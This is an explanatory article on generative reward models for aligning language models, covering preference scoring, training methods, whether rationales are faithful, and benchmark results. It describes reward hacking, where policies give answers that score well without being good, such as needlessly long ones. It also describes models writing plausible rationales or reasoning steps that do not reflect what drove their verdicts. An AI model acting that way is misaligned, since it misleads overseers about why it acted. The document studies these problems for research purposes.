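# Generative reward models for aligning language models: are they more transparent and more adaptable?

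## Reward models and the two claims made for the generative kind

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers use one when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. For example, no formula defines a kind reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, but most people can say which of two replies they would prefer to receive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such preferences into a training signal. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on a very large body of text.

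The usual reward model, called a scalar reward model, outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes text, usually the reasons for its judgment, and gives its score or verdict in or after that text. Writing takes time, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that generative models usually respond more slowly. In return, proponents promise better accuracy, and also alignment that people can inspect and adjust to different standards.

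### From human choices to a training signal

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to change the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with a label for the better one. In the standard procedure, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Reward Models*, the instruction-following model generates both answers and a person ranks them. The label can also come from another AI system, or from an automatic check where one exists. Most datasets record the choice but not the reason for it, as Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything*, and many public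 ones do not document the standard that the annotators applied.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores as follows:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

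If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the chance that a person prefers A is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a 3-point lead for A gives 95%.

The developer observes the annotators' choices but not the scores, and fits the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and choosing B produces the larger correction. The reward model is generally a copy of the instruction-following model with an extra layer that outputs one number instead of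 the next word.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes all this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the score reflects whatever features of the answers the annotators were responding to. If they tended to pick longer answers, length contributes to the score, but readers can't tell that from the score alone.

In the third step the policy writes several answers to each of many prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the words of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so. The quantity to maximise, in the form that Mahan and colleagues give, is the average over prompts x and answers y of

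r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers accept this penalty because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". If a policy is optimized hard enough, it learns to give answers that score well without being good, such as needlessly long ones, which researchers call reward hacking. Whatever the reward model responds to, wanted or unwanted, shapes the policy, so a developer who can see what that is has some chance of correcting it before it affects the policy.

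### One pair, judged both ways

Mahan and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B names sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals.

A scalar reward model might give A 2.0 and B 1.0 (the pair is real, but the numbers are illustrative). By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean a 73% chance that a person prefers A, but they don't show why A scored higher. The same scores could result from B's extra animal, which goes against the prompt, or from a learned bonus for short answers.

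Mahan and colleagues trained a generative reward model and gave it two answers to a user who had asked for two animal species. In its rationale, written before the verdict, the model wrote that A lacked depth and B had more detail, but that B named three species. It ended by favouring A, which "directly answers the question by naming two animal species". A judge without that training, a language model simply asked to evaluate answers, wrote just as fluently about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, but favoured B for its fuller list. A reader can see where the second rationale went wrong, which a pair of scores would not have shown. But reading either rationale more closely cannot establish whether it records what actually produced the verdict.

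### The claims in their proponents' words

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, make the claim of transparency most directly. They trained a family of reasoning reward models, generative reward models that reason at length before giving a verdict. They write that scalar models are "opaque, offering no intermediate reasoning steps to justify the model's decisions". In the abstract, they say they "hypothesize and validate" that reasoning "significantly enhances RM's interpretability and performance", and Chen and colleagues (2026) kept that sentence in the version that appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Other writers treat the point as settled. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, calls written critiques "more expressive and interpretable than scalar rewards", and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits generative models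 with "greater interpretability and accuracy".

Chen and colleagues measured performance on three benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the answers labelled as better. They report no measurement of interpretability, and their evidence for it is a case study of a single prompt, "symptoms of sickle-cell disease", with two answers. The RM-R1 rationale contains four weighted criteria, with accuracy first at 40%, an objection that two of the symptoms in answer A are not typical of the disease, and a final verdict for B. A comparison model that had not first learned from worked examples of reasoning chose A for its range and tidy order. Chen and colleagues conclude from this case that the judging process is transparent and that the model follows its own criteria faithfully, but they did not test whether the criteria affected the verdict. Their ethics statement records that the work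 involved no human subjects, so they also did not test whether readers gained anything from the rationale.

One of the two medical objections is doubtful. It dismisses vision loss, which is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease because sickled cells can block the small vessels of the retina. A reader with medical knowledge can catch this mistake only because the model wrote it down, which is an advantage of written reasons. The mistake is also a warning, because this example was chosen to show the method at its best.

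Yu and colleagues state the adaptability claim most clearly. They argue that training on fixed preference data produces "rigid alignment to single, implicit preference distributions". A customer service chatbot may need short answers and a research assistant detailed ones, so the same two answers should get different rewards in each setting. The usual remedy is to collect new preferences and train again. Their generative reward model takes a written principle as input along with each prompt, and they say it excels "in adapting to novel principles without retraining".

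Mahan and colleagues instead write that generative reward models hold "promise" for pluralistic alignment (aligning a model with people whose views differ and may conflict) because such models can represent the reasons behind a preference. They say this in their conclusion and do not test it in their experiments. They did test another claim, that generative models judge more accurately on tasks unlike those in the training data.

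The adaptability of generative reward models may not come from writing out reasons. Yu and colleagues' complaint about fixed data also covers generative and reasoning reward models, since these usually learn from the same bare choices. Yu and colleagues define their task as a function that takes a principle, a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which a model could do without writing any reasoning. The adaptability may therefore come from the reward model's input, regardless of the text it produces.

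### What "transparent" could mean

A rationale might be faithful, meaning it states what caused the verdict. It might be human-consistent, meaning it gives the same reasons a human judge gave. Or it might help people find errors in the verdict. People who claim interpretability seldom specify which of these they mean.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and argued that an explanation can have either without the other. A generative reward model writes its rationale before its verdict, but this order does not guarantee that the rationale is faithful. The model computes each word from everything that precedes it, so the verdict's inputs include the prompt and the two answers as well as the rationale. A learned bonus for length can therefore affect the verdict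 directly while the rationale is about accuracy. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text in general may describe a valid path to the answer that differs from the one the computation took. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent interpretability as "a claim until proven otherwise".

An explanation's faithfulness is hard to prove because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on proxies, which can disagree from task to task and model to model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation method to be faithful in every case, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

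Human consistency is easier to measure because it compares two texts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, reached the same verdict as the human expert. The reasons from o3 matched three of the expert's four, including the broken length limit, while those from o3-mini matched none and instead praised emojis and clear labels. A developer has good cause to prefer o3, because its stated standards look like human ones.

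But the match does not show that those standards determined the verdict. A model that has learned from human explanations can reproduce them while reaching its verdict on other grounds, and Jacovi and Goldberg use such a system as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. Conversely, a judge that picked the longer answer for its length, and said so, would give a faithful explanation that any sensible expert would reject. Plausibility and faithfulness are still conflated in current work. *RightDiff* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that accurate verdicts do not guarantee "faithful evaluation", although both groups compared rationales with reference reasons and not with the causes of the verdict.

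An explanation's helpfulness depends on the reader as much as on the text. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. A gain in human accuracy is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation may also fail to help, because it may be too long or too technical for anyone to use. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that users may over-rely on explanations that are convincing but wrong.

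### What "adaptable" could mean

A reward model adapts to written criteria if its verdicts change correctly when someone changes those criteria. The natural test is to keep the same two answers, replace "prefer the brief answer" with "prefer the thorough one", and check that the verdict changes accordingly.

Adapting to particular people is harder because they rarely state their criteria, so the reward model has to work from a profile or from past choices. A Bradley–Terry model that assigns one score to each answer cannot represent differences between people's preferences. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, so A outscores B for everyone, and training pushes the policy towards A even when it serves the 40%. Mahan and colleagues object to this "single point estimate". Written reasons do not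 solve the problem by themselves, because a generative model that has to choose between A and B also gives one verdict unless it has some information about whose preference counts.

On an unfamiliar task, a reward model has to apply the same standard to new subject matter, as when a model trained on general chat has to judge computer code. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially scalar ones, still struggle with such shifts.

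Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model that follows the instruction "prefer the brief answer" may still be unable to work out that a given user likes brief answers. One that predicts a user's choices from that user's history may be unable to follow a new written rule. A model can also do very well on unfamiliar tasks while ignoring criteria and users, if every test pair has a single correct label. Most available test pairs do, since existing benchmarks, as Yu and colleagues observe, often assume that everyone has the same preferences.

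## How generative reward models are built and trained

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, but a generative reward model writes its judgments as text. Developers must decide how to turn a written judgment into a number and what to reward when training the model to write judgments. Both decisions affect how much a rationale can reveal about the verdict.

### From text to a number

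The simplest output is a choice between two answers. The model reads the prompt and both answers, writes its reasons and ends with a letter in a fixed format that a short program can extract. But this ranks only two answers, and a policy in training usually writes several answers to each prompt and needs a reward for each one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two ways to compare more than two answers. In a round robin, the reward model compares every answer with every other, and the developer converts the wins and losses into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. This takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. A knockout tournament takes only seven, but it finds the best answer without properly ranking the rest, so it suits picking one answer better than it suits training.

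A model can instead write a score for each answer, such as 7 out of 10. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which uses this format partly because it works for one answer, two or many. But whole-number scores are coarse, so if two answers both get a 7, the policy learns nothing about which is better.

A third option is to use the model's probabilities in place of the verdict it writes. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At the point where the verdict belongs, the developer can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". Mahan and colleagues propose comparing each new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. If p is the probability that the new answer wins, its reward is

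log( p / (1 − p) )

Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts a preference probability into a reward, so a probability of 73% gives a reward of about 1.0. A generative model can therefore replace a scalar model in the usual training procedure.

The same idea works for written scores. The developer multiplies each possible score x by its probability p(x) and adds up the results, which gives the expected score:

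expected score = Σ x · p(x)

Suppose that a model scores an answer 6 with probability 0.2, 7 with probability 0.5 and 8 with probability 0.3. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. For another answer, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the expected score is 6.9. The most probable score is 7 for both answers, so they would tie if only that score were used. But the expected score is harder to explain, because an even split between 4 and 10 also gives 7, and the model will not write a rationale for a score of 7.1.

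When the model writes a rationale before its verdict, the probability of the verdict depends on that rationale. Once the model has written that A is more suitable, for example, the verdict "A" is almost certain. To find out how strongly the model favours A overall, a developer has to sample several rationales and average the probability of "A" across them.

### Voting over several samples

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different rationales and verdicts. With pairwise choices, the developer can take the majority verdict, as Mahan and colleagues did with 32 samples per pair. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues add up each answer's scores. Thirty-two scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 32 and 320, so ties become rare. Liu and colleagues also shuffle the answers before each sample, so that any bias towards the first answer tends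 to cancel out.

If a model judges a pair correctly 70% of the time and its samples are independent, a majority vote of five samples is correct 84% of the time. But on a pair that it judges correctly only 40% of the time, the same vote is correct just 32% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random mistakes but reinforces a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Voting also makes the verdict harder to explain. If 20 rationales favour A and 12 favour B, the verdict comes from the count, and none of the 32 rationales gives the reason for it. With DeepSeek-GRM, the rationales may not even use the same criteria, because the model writes new principles for each sample.

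Liu and colleagues get a further gain from a second model, which they call a meta reward model. It scores each sampled judgment, and only the higher-scoring half are counted in the vote. The meta reward model is a scalar model trained on labels that record whether a judgment picked the right answer, so it doesn't explain why it scores one judgment's reasoning above another's.

### Prompted judges and filtered rationales

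A prompted judge needs no training. When Mahan and colleagues asked a small Llama model for only its verdict, it agreed with the labels on 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Writing out reasons first can evidently improve verdicts, as agreement rose to 68% when the model did so, although that version also had the benefit of a vote.

A prompted judge still applies whatever standards it picked up in general training, which is why the judge in the ocean-animals example went wrong. Preference data could correct the judge, but they contain no reasons for it to imitate. Mahan and colleagues therefore had the model generate its own, using a 2022 method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). The model writes a rationale and a verdict for each pair. The developer discards every rationale that led to the wrong verdict, trains the model to reproduce the others, and repeats the process with the updated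 model.

On its own, this filter did almost nothing, and the trained model judged about as well as the untrained one. Mahan and colleagues had more success when they also used the failures. They matched rationales that reached the right verdict with rationales that reached the wrong one, and trained on the matches with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The loss for one match is

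−log σ( β [ log( π(right) / π₀(right) ) − log( π(wrong) / π₀(wrong) ) ] )

π(right) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the rationale with the right verdict, π₀(right) is the probability the reference model assigned to it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces each score with how much more probable a rationale has become since training began. It falls as the rationale with the right verdict becomes more probable relative to the one with the wrong verdict.

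Mahan and colleagues also tried giving a model the correct verdict and asking for a rationale that led to it. A reward model trained on these rationales did as well as the DPO version on familiar tasks, but worse than the untrained judge on unfamiliar ones. They suspect that the rationales differed too much from those the model would write by itself. The method also poses a problem for transparency, because every training rationale justifies a verdict supplied in advance, and the reward model learns to write in that style before giving its own verdicts.

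DeepSeek-GRM adds a step by first writing the principles that a good answer to the prompt should meet. It then critiques each answer and scores them. Liu and colleagues chose this design after a small experiment with GPT-4o. Principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself did not improve its accuracy, but a selected set of principles raised it by roughly two points. They selected the principles that had led to correct scores, so some of the gain may come from using the right answers to choose them.

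To train the model, Liu and colleagues first had an existing one, DeepSeek-V2.5, judge each training item three times. They discarded the wrong judgments and dropped items that it judged correctly all three times, because these were too easy. Since it judged some items wrongly every time, they also collected judgments with the right answer included in the prompt as a hint. The hinted judgments sometimes took a "shortcut", especially on reasoning tasks, giving a correct verdict with a critique that didn't contain the reasoning needed to reach it. A filter that checks only verdicts keeps such critiques. They took this as a reason to add reinforcement learning.

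### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In this stage the reward model takes the policy's place in ordinary RLHF, and a simple rule scores the judgments it writes. DeepSeek-GRM receives +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best, with no tie, and −1 otherwise. RM-R1 and *Reward Reasoning Model* likewise use +1 for choosing the right answer of a pair and −1 for choosing the wrong one. This is outcome supervision, since the reward depends only on the verdict and not on the reasons given for it.

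All three projects use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each training item, the model writes a group of judgments. GRPO compares the reward of each judgment, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = ( r − group mean ) / group standard deviation

Training makes a judgment more probable if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than the group's average, and less probable if its advantage is negative. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group's mean instead.

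Liu and colleagues use groups of four. If three judgments are right and one is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Each right judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. (These values depend on the formula used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The other common formula gives 0.5 and −1.5.) If all four judgments are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, so there is little point in training on items that the model always gets right.

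Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to items that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as Lambert describes. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, compared with −1.73 for the single mistake above. GRPO also limits how much any one update can change the model, and adds the same kind of Kullback–Leibler penalty as ordinary RLHF. When Liu and colleagues set this penalty too low for DeepSeek-GRM, the model's performance tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, and the model became biased towards some subjects.

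Under outcome supervision, GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage. If a rationale contains a false statement but ends with the right verdict, training makes the false statement more probable along with the rest of the judgment. Over many samples, statements that help the model reach the right verdict should appear more often in rewarded judgments and so become more probable, while statements that don't affect the verdict become more or less probable by chance.

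A reward model's judgments can also get longer during training without getting more careful. The GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each judgment, so a wrong judgment of 1,000 tokens gets only a tenth as much correction per token as a wrong one of 100 tokens. *OR Else* cites later work, Dr. GRPO, that identified a bias towards longer outputs and proposed a corrected formula.

RM-R1 and *Reward Reasoning Model* differ mainly in what comes before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first trained RM-R1 on about 8,700 worked examples. To produce them, they showed strong models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and asked them to justify that choice. The resulting model follows a prompt to sort each task into one of two types. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the answers against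 them, as in the sickle-cell example. For mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, it first solves the problem and then checks both answers against its own solution. Reinforcement learning was stable when it followed training on the worked examples. When Chen and colleagues left them out, the judgments grew steadily longer and the reward dropped sharply near the end.

*Reward Reasoning Model* trains its reward models without example judgments. It starts from models that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1 and trains them with GRPO on about 420,000 preference pairs. Some of the labels come from GPT-4o and many from automatic checks of answers to problems with known solutions, so the "right" verdict was not always chosen by a person. The paper says that generative reward models produce "interpretable and faithful feedback", but its training rewards only the choice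 of answer, not interpretability or faithfulness.

### How much a right verdict says about the reasons

Outcome supervision works well when a model is unlikely to be right by chance. A worthless derivation will almost never reach the correct answer to a mathematics problem whose answer could be any number, but a preference pair has only two possible verdicts. If a reward model judges 1,000 pairs using rationales that have no bearing on which answer is better, its verdicts amount to coin flips. About 500 will be right, and training will reward the worthless rationales that came with them. Scoring each answer from 1 to 10 barely helps, because two scores picked at random tie 10% of the time and still put the better answer strictly ahead 45% of the time.

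A real model will be somewhere in between. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 rationales are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other 600 are worthless and lead to the right verdict half the time. The model gets 700 verdicts right, or 70%, but 300 of those 700 verdicts, or 43%, have worthless rationales. Under the same assumptions, a model with 90% accuracy would have worthless rationales for 100 of its 900 correct verdicts, or 11%.

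How much harm this does depends on the training method. A filter that keeps every rationale with a correct verdict gives the 300 worthless ones the same weight as the 400 sound ones. Reinforcement learning is less affected, because a sound rationale earns +1 every time and a worthless one averages zero over many attempts. If the worthless rationales' verdicts are in fact random, they add noise and slow training, but the model should still learn to favor sound reasoning eventually.

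A harder case is a verdict that is better than random for reasons the rationale leaves out. If the labels favour the longer answer in 65% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer answer receives an average reward of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, whatever it writes about accuracy or tone. A model that recognises the better answer 90% of the time without using its rationale receives 0.80, and more samples will not expose the problem because the verdicts are good. In both cases, the training reward does not encourage the model to connect its reasons with its verdict. Some developers now use rationale supervision, which also scores the reasons.

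### What the order of reasons and verdict guarantees

If a model gives its verdict before explaining it, the explanation cannot have caused the verdict. The explanation may still name the considerations used in the model's internal computation, but nothing in the design makes this likely.

Reasons written before the verdict can affect it, and the closing sentence nearly always does, because it typically names the better answer and the verdict repeats it. Changing that sentence would probably change the verdict, but it wouldn't show whether the sentence depended on the analysis above it. To find that out, a researcher has to alter the analysis and see what happens.

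Liu and colleagues also tested another design, in which a model writes a critique and an extra output layer then produces a number. When they sampled this model repeatedly, voting hardly improved its accuracy. They attributed this to the numbers, which varied little "even though the critique has changed a lot". The critiques may have differed in wording but agreed in substance, or the number may have depended mostly on the prompt and the answer, which the model could still see. Their experiment measured the benefit of voting, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

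Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the question where they could control everything. They trained very small language models from scratch on two million arithmetic problems, each with one written step between the problem and the answer. An example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because the arithmetic wraps around at 97, as a clock wraps around at 12. In some training examples, the researchers replaced the 18 in the written step with a random number but left the final answer correct. In others, they corrupted a number in the problem. After training, they changed the written step and checked whether the model's answer changed too. A model that uses its written step should give the answer that follows from the altered step, while one that skips it will give the answer to the original problem.

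Whether models used or ignored the written steps depended on the errors in the training data. Models used the steps when few contained errors, but switched abruptly to ignoring them above a critical error rate. When 10% of the steps and 1% of the problems contained errors, a model first relied on the step, then became uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and finally ignored the step. With these rates swapped, it kept using the step. Wang and colleagues explain the initial reliance on the step by a preference for simple rules, since finishing "18 − 19" takes one operation and solving the whole problem takes two. In support of this, models tolerated more errors in the written step when the original problem was harder. Wang and colleagues also report more skipping when a problem contained a shortcut, such as a multiplication by zero. That result is less secure, because they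 describe the relevant measure as lower in these cases, and by their own definition a lower value means less skipping.

In a generative reward model, the prompt and two answers correspond to the arithmetic problem, the rationale to the written step, and the verdict to the final answer. Keeping every rationale that reached the right verdict means that some faulty rationales are kept with correct verdicts, as in the data that taught the small models to skip the written step. If 43% of the kept rationales are worthless, as in the example above, a model that learns to predict the verdict will do better by relying less on them.

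The comparison has limits. Judging two answers directly is much less reliable than small-number arithmetic, so a model has more to gain from using a rationale. Wang and colleagues also studied only next-token training, in which a model learns to reproduce given text. Their result therefore bears on the STaR filter, DeepSeek-GRM's first stage and RM-R1's worked examples, but they leave reinforcement learning to future work. They do show that a model can learn to write correct-looking steps and ignore them because this predicts the training data better.

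### The cost of writing reasons

A scalar reward model runs once for each answer, but a generative one runs once for every token it writes. Chen and colleagues trained versions of their model with limits ranging from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgment and found that accuracy rose with the limit, so the most accurate judgments also take the most compute.

The choices described above multiply the computation required. If a policy writes eight answers to a prompt, a reward model that compares every pair makes 28 comparisons. With five votes per comparison and 1,000 tokens per rationale, it writes 28 × 5 × 1,000 = 140,000 tokens to reward the answers to a single prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative models' slower speed inhibits their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They add that taking eight samples in parallel does not increase the waiting time much, although it still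 uses about eight times the computation for writing. For high-volume uses, Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest in their survey lighter models or cascades, in which a check that needs little computation handles the easy cases and passes on the rest.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model reason at length only when it is uncertain. The system, E-GRM, first produces five answers without written reasoning. If at least four agree, it accepts the common answer. Otherwise it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 58% of cases needed no long reasoning.

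Xue and colleagues state that this cuts the waiting time by 62% and the computation by 49%, with no loss of accuracy. The measurements in their table imply savings of only about a third in each case. E-GRM took 2.2 seconds per problem and 15.7 trillion operations, while a version that always reasoned took 3.4 seconds and 23.4 trillion operations. The 49% is how much more computation the always-reasoning version used than E-GRM. Saving a third is still useful, and E-GRM was also slightly more accurate.

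Skipping the reasoning brings these savings but leaves developers with no rationale to inspect. Quick verdicts can also agree and still be wrong. For example, all five might favour an answer merely because it is longer, a problem that a written rationale might have helped someone notice. Agreement is also weaker evidence for preferences than for mathematics, because random guesses at a numerical answer seldom coincide. A reward model guessing at random between two answers would give at least four matching verdicts out of five, and so skip its reasoning, on 37.5% of pairs. Requiring all five verdicts to match would reduce this to about 6%, but the model would then have to reason at length more often.

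## Accuracy on benchmarks of human preference

The extra computation needed to write reasons may be worthwhile if the reasons lead to better verdicts. The usual evidence is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and answers whose makers have already decided which answer to each prompt is best. Many published comparisons are between models that differ in size, training data and other ways, so a higher score could have several causes. A few experiments hold the base model (the language model that developers start from) and the training data fixed, and these deserve the most weight.

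### Three benchmarks and their scoring

The most widely used benchmark, RewardBench, consists of pairs of answers in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 prompts, of which about 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer among four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A model that ranks a good answer above a bad one 90% of the time would score 90% on pairs, but only 0.9³, or 73%, on sets of four if its mistakes are independent.

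The six domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, focus (keeping to the question), precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and ties. The final score is a plain average of the six, so the 160 items on precise instructions count as much as the 495 on focus. A ties item has several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by more than the gap between its highest and lowest scores for right answers. If it gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.0 and "brown" 3.5, the order is correct, but the margin of 0.5 between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the gap of 1.0 between "red" and "green". Some researchers leave this domain out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, also sets aside another 500 items for developing its method, so two scores "on RewardBench 2" may not be comparable.

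*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) measures how easily style misleads a reward model. In one example, the right answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and a wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A scalar reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above that of the right answer.

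RM-Bench has three versions of each right and wrong answer: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, easy accuracy the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best scalar models of 2024, scored 46.6% on hard accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

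*JudgeBench* (2024) has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge that compares answers evaluates each pair twice, once in each order, to limit the effect of position. A scalar model scores each answer separately, and the higher score counts as its choice. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first reward models tested had accuracies between 59% and 64%, and even GPT-4o often did little better than guessing.

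These benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can recognise a mistake, although researchers often call them tests of human preference. JudgeBench's labels are based on objective correctness, and RM-Bench's wrong answers are either good answers with errors inserted or failed attempts. Malik and colleagues chose correctness as their criterion because preferences are subjective. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a reward model can spot a wrong derivation than that it can tell which of two condolence letters people would rather receive.

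### The same base model and the same data

Mahan and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in 2024, building every model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. A scalar model, a generative model that gave only a verdict, and a generative model that wrote reasons first all agreed with the labels on about 73% to 74% of new pairs from the same collection. On RewardBench, which was unfamiliar to all three, the model that wrote reasons scored 81.9%, the verdict-only model scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower still. The model that wrote reasons outscored the verdict-only model mainly on safety.

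The gaps were wider after training on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems. The scalar model was slightly better on familiar pairs, at about 94% against 90%. But on the reasoning items in RewardBench it did worse than guessing, while the verdict-only model scored 70.8% and the model that wrote reasons scored 87.2%. On the remaining items, an untrained judge scored 78.0%, higher than any of the trained models, though the model that wrote reasons came close at 75.0%.

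Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, found a similar reversal with a generative model that gives only a verdict, without written reasons. They trained this model and a scalar model from the same Llama model on 400,000 pairs. The scalar model was more accurate on pairs like those in the training data (69.3% to 66.8%) but less accurate on RewardBench (74.1% to 80.0%). Two smaller models, with 3 billion parameters each, showed the same reversal.

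This is surprising because the two designs minimise almost the same loss. Suppose the right verdict is "A", and let d be the amount by which the model's raw score for the token "A" exceeds its raw score for "B". The loss for GRAM is then

−log σ(d) + ε · d

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second comes from label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence. With ε at 0.1, as in GRAM, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right verdict a probability of 90%. Wang and colleagues suspect that scalar models overfit because their task is too easy. A verdict-only model has to process an instruction and both answers as one text, which makes training harder and may force it to learn something more general. They did not test this explanation directly, but one of their results fits it. When they also trained the 8-billion-parameter scalar model on ordinary text generation, its RewardBench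 score rose to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap, although the same training made the smaller scalar model worse.

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the same preference data, one with reasons and one with verdicts only. The reasoning version scored only 0.5 points higher on RewardBench, but 3.7 points higher on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB, a benchmark that measures agreement with the judgments of people or language models. However, the reasoning version had also gone through reinforcement learning, and the verdict-only version had not. In a smaller comparison on about 9,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning for either model, the gains from reasoning were 0.2, 1.5 and 5.1 points, respectively.

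Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) added written reasons to the earlier GRAM approach in *GRAM-R²*. They first trained a separate model to write reasons for a given verdict, using 40,500 pairs with human explanations. This model then wrote reasons for a million labelled pairs, and the reward model learned from the results. In three further rounds, the reward model predicted the better answer in 500,000 unlabelled pairs, the separate model wrote reasons for those predictions, and the reward model also learned from the predictions and reasons. The scalar and verdict-only comparison models learned only from the labelled pairs.

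| Experiment | Test | Scalar | Verdict only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | RewardBench | lower than verdict only | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| Mahan and colleagues, UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning items | below 50 | 70.8 | 87.2 |
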